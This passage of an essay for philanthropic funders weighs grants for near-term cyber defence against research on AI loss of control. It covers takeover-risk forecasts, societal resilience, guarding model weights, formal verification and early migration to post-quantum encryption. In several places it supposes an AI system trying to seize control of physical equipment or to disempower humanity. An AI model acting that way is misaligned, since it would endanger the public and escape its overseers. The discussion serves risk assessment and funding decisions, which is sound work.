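He also expects AI to improve much faster once it does more of the research. He pointed to a test that uses freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now do about 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He said AI made more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, though he conceded that machine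 learning is messier and needs more computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, Infobae reports. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), reports that by November he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano has no quantitative model of the risk and calls any figure a subjective opinion.

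If forecasts like these are right, loss of control is a near-term risk. It could happen before Hewlett's five-year programme ends and before many utilities next replace their pump controllers. A foundation that funds only work on present threats would then have no reason to exclude it.

In the September figures, 11 percentage points of risk fall in the second and third years. In the model above, a one-year research project would finish in time to affect those 11 points and would be worth $8.8 million, almost five times as much as the pump grant. A three-year project would finish too late to affect any of the 15 points, and its value would depend entirely on the risk that remained afterwards. Short forecasts therefore favour quick research on AI control but weaken the case for a new doctoral programme in the same subject. A funder who accepts Christiano's forecasts should ask how soon a grant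 will produce results, as Hewlett's staff already like to do.

Funders have some reason to be cautious about forecast dates. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. The two forecasts may not describe exactly the same thing, but he admits that AI has advanced much faster than he expected. He may well be right to have changed his mind, but a forecast that has changed this much in three years could change again before a five-year grant ends.

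Other people who take AI seriously expect a wider range of dates. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* puts the chance of AI able to do 90% of office-type jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. By those estimates, a three-year research project has a better than even chance of finishing before such AI arrives, and slower work such as training new researchers keeps some of its value.

### The case for resilience

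The day after Christiano's first lecture, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new nonprofit, STABL, with a different view of what to fund. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and call societal resilience "the most neglected component today".

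Narayanan and Kapoor had gone further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI's large economic and social effects would take decades, and argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. In the model's terms, they were warning that the share of harm averted by some long-term grants could be negative.

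Both sides take the automation of AI research seriously but disagree about how far it has progressed. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between open-ended work and tasks with answers that a program can check, where AI has advanced rapidly. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Christiano's example, mathematics, is one of the checkable tasks. But AI can speed up research a good deal without writing a publishable paper alone, because people can choose the questions and leave the programming to AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined private data at Anthropic and found progress consistent with a doubling of pace.

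Foundations could pay for better evidence on this. Christiano complains that AI companies hold most of the important information, and STABL plans to repeat its tests on newer models. The results would help funders on either side, and most would arrive within a year.

A hospital may take years to adopt new software, which delays both the benefits of AI and some of its harms. But criminals can use AI against the hospital whether or not it has adopted any. If human institutions are the bottleneck, attackers can use new models before defenders do, so the argument supports spending on resilience more strongly than it supports a relaxed view of the danger.

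The claim that resilience is the most neglected defence is plausible for small utilities but much less so for large companies, which already buy a lot of protection. Founders Pledge, which worries about the same extreme risks as Coefficient, also considers resilience neglected. It adds that resilience can help against several dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war, so a donor needn't guess which will come first. Kapoor and colleagues are setting up an organisation to work on resilience, so they have an interest in calling it neglected. According to Infobae, Gizmodo made a similar point about AI safety groups that raise money on urgent warnings, but thought it cynical to look only at that interest.

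Resilience would help against some of what Christiano fears. An AI system that tried to seize control of physical equipment would look for the same exposed controllers that human attackers use. Founders Pledge says resilience measures raise the level of ability an AI would need to disempower humanity. But measures such as changing a town's passwords would make no difference against a system that could defeat the US military. Resilience matters most while AI systems are dangerous but can still be defeated, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

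### Protecting model weights and proving software correct

Protecting model weights appeals to both near-term and long-term funders. Near-term funders want to stop criminals from copying a model and removing its safeguards. Christiano argues that good security would also make it possible for a company to delay releasing a dangerous model. He fears that otherwise someone would steal the model or the techniques behind it. The company would then have a rival with the same system and perhaps less caution, and would find it very hard to keep waiting.

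The two reasons lead to the same first steps but different total costs. RAND's third security level is meant to stop criminal gangs, which might satisfy a funder worried about ransomware. Christiano's argument requires security against the most capable states, with separate networks and specially designed buildings. thezvi doubts that anyone could protect a model from a state once the model runs on rented computers across much of the world, and thinks protection might be possible only for models that a company keeps to itself.

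Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available regardless. Open-weight models are only months behind closed models on cyber tasks, so even a company that guards its weights perfectly may gain only months of protection from criminals. Those months are worth having if somebody uses them to repair hospitals' software or finish safety tests on the next model.

Verified software also has uses on both timescales. An ordinary test runs a program on some examples, so it can miss an input that makes the program fail. Formal verification starts with a precise statement of what the program must do, then proves mathematically that the code does it for every possible input. For a pump controller, it might prove that no command can raise the pressure above a set limit.

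Formal verification is useful for the software that controls today's pumps, and it will matter more as AI writes code faster than people can read it. A small, trusted program can check a proof that code meets its specification, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Coefficient, which backed the verification company Theorem, says better AI has made such proofs easier to produce on a large scale.

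A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. If engineers don't account for a faulty pressure sensor in that statement, a controller can be proven correct and still burst a pipe. Nobody knows how to state "this AI will not try to take over" precisely enough to prove it, so verification can make the systems around an AI safer but can't guarantee how the AI itself will behave.

### A distant risk that moved closer

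Much of the internet relies on encryption that is secure only because certain mathematical problems are very hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them. Post-quantum encryption uses different problems that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Until recently, officials in the United States and Britain were aiming for a switch at the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

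AI then began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing was nearly ideal, because the world was already changing its encryption and could test the candidate replacements before adopting them.

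On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. But both companies will now move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

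Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are, but the companies' schedules are fairly good evidence, because changing a large company's encryption years early is expensive and awkward.

People designed the new standards to resist quantum computers, but the urgent problem turned out to be AI that is good at mathematics. The standards still help because they don't share the weaknesses that the two companies found. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, reported that post-quantum encryption already protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Adoption could not have reached that level if everyone had waited until December to begin.

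Some of the harm also starts long before anyone can break the encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. If a hospital starts changing its systems in 2027 and needs five years, it will send its last records under the old encryption in about 2031. If those records have to stay private for thirty years, the old encryption must hold until about 2061, and no later grant can protect copies that adversaries already have.

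One such case doesn't show that other distant risks will also come closer. People will remember it more readily than the dangers that stayed distant. The security of the new encryption standards is also uncertain. On 30 November, Anthropic said that separate research had made it somewhat less confident in the long-term security of two of them, although it had found no practical way to break either, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Experts therefore advise organisations to continue moving to the new standards but to choose systems whose encryption they can easily replace again.

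The announcement also changes what a foundation should pay for. Large technology companies and national security agencies now have good reason to fund their own move to post-quantum encryption, but small utilities and hospitals may not keep up. The NSA's steps for operators of national security systems include listing every place they use vulnerable encryption and replacing some hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Some devices have parts that nobody can upgrade after purchase, so a town that buys the wrong pump controller next year could be stuck with it for decades. A foundation could pay once for a standard purchasing clause and a simple inventory tool that thousands of utilities could use.

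### Where the aims still compete

If a utility with one IT employee still has factory passwords on its controllers, it should change them before working on post-quantum encryption, because an attacker who can log in doesn't need to break the encryption. A grant that sends the employee on a course about quantum computing could leave the town less safe that year by delaying that work. Adding post-quantum encryption when the utility next buys equipment would take much less of the employee's time.

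Funders face the same problem in dividing their money, as Hewlett does with its $20 million a year. OpenAI's spending looks heavily weighted toward near-term protection. The $1 billion it promised for defending essential services is 133 times the $7.5 million it gave to the Alignment Project, where a typical award is between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today. Part of the gap comes from counting credits at OpenAI's own valuation, and OpenAI also pays for safety research inside the company. Credits can't pay researchers' salaries, so much of the near-term funding was never available for long-term work.

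Near-term and long-term work can share money more easily than people. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced Christiano's lectures by urging listeners to take full-time jobs reducing the danger if they could. A good security engineer who follows that advice is more likely to guard model weights than to work for a rural electricity cooperative. Plumbers who fit relief valves don't face that choice, so the two fields compete mainly for security engineers, cryptographers, verification specialists and the few grantmakers who can judge their proposals. Funders could ease this competition by paying to train more of them, but if Christiano's dates are right, most of the trainees will arrive too late.

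The two aims can also lead to conflicting policies. Christiano wants to slow the development of the most advanced AI until security and alignment catch up. Many defenders want better models as soon as possible, to find flaws before criminals do. A pause would give defenders time to repair old software with the models they already have. But if only the leading companies paused, open-weight models would keep improving, and defenders would lose some of their lead over attackers. A foundation could easily fund one grantee to argue for the pause and another to ask for earlier access to the next model.
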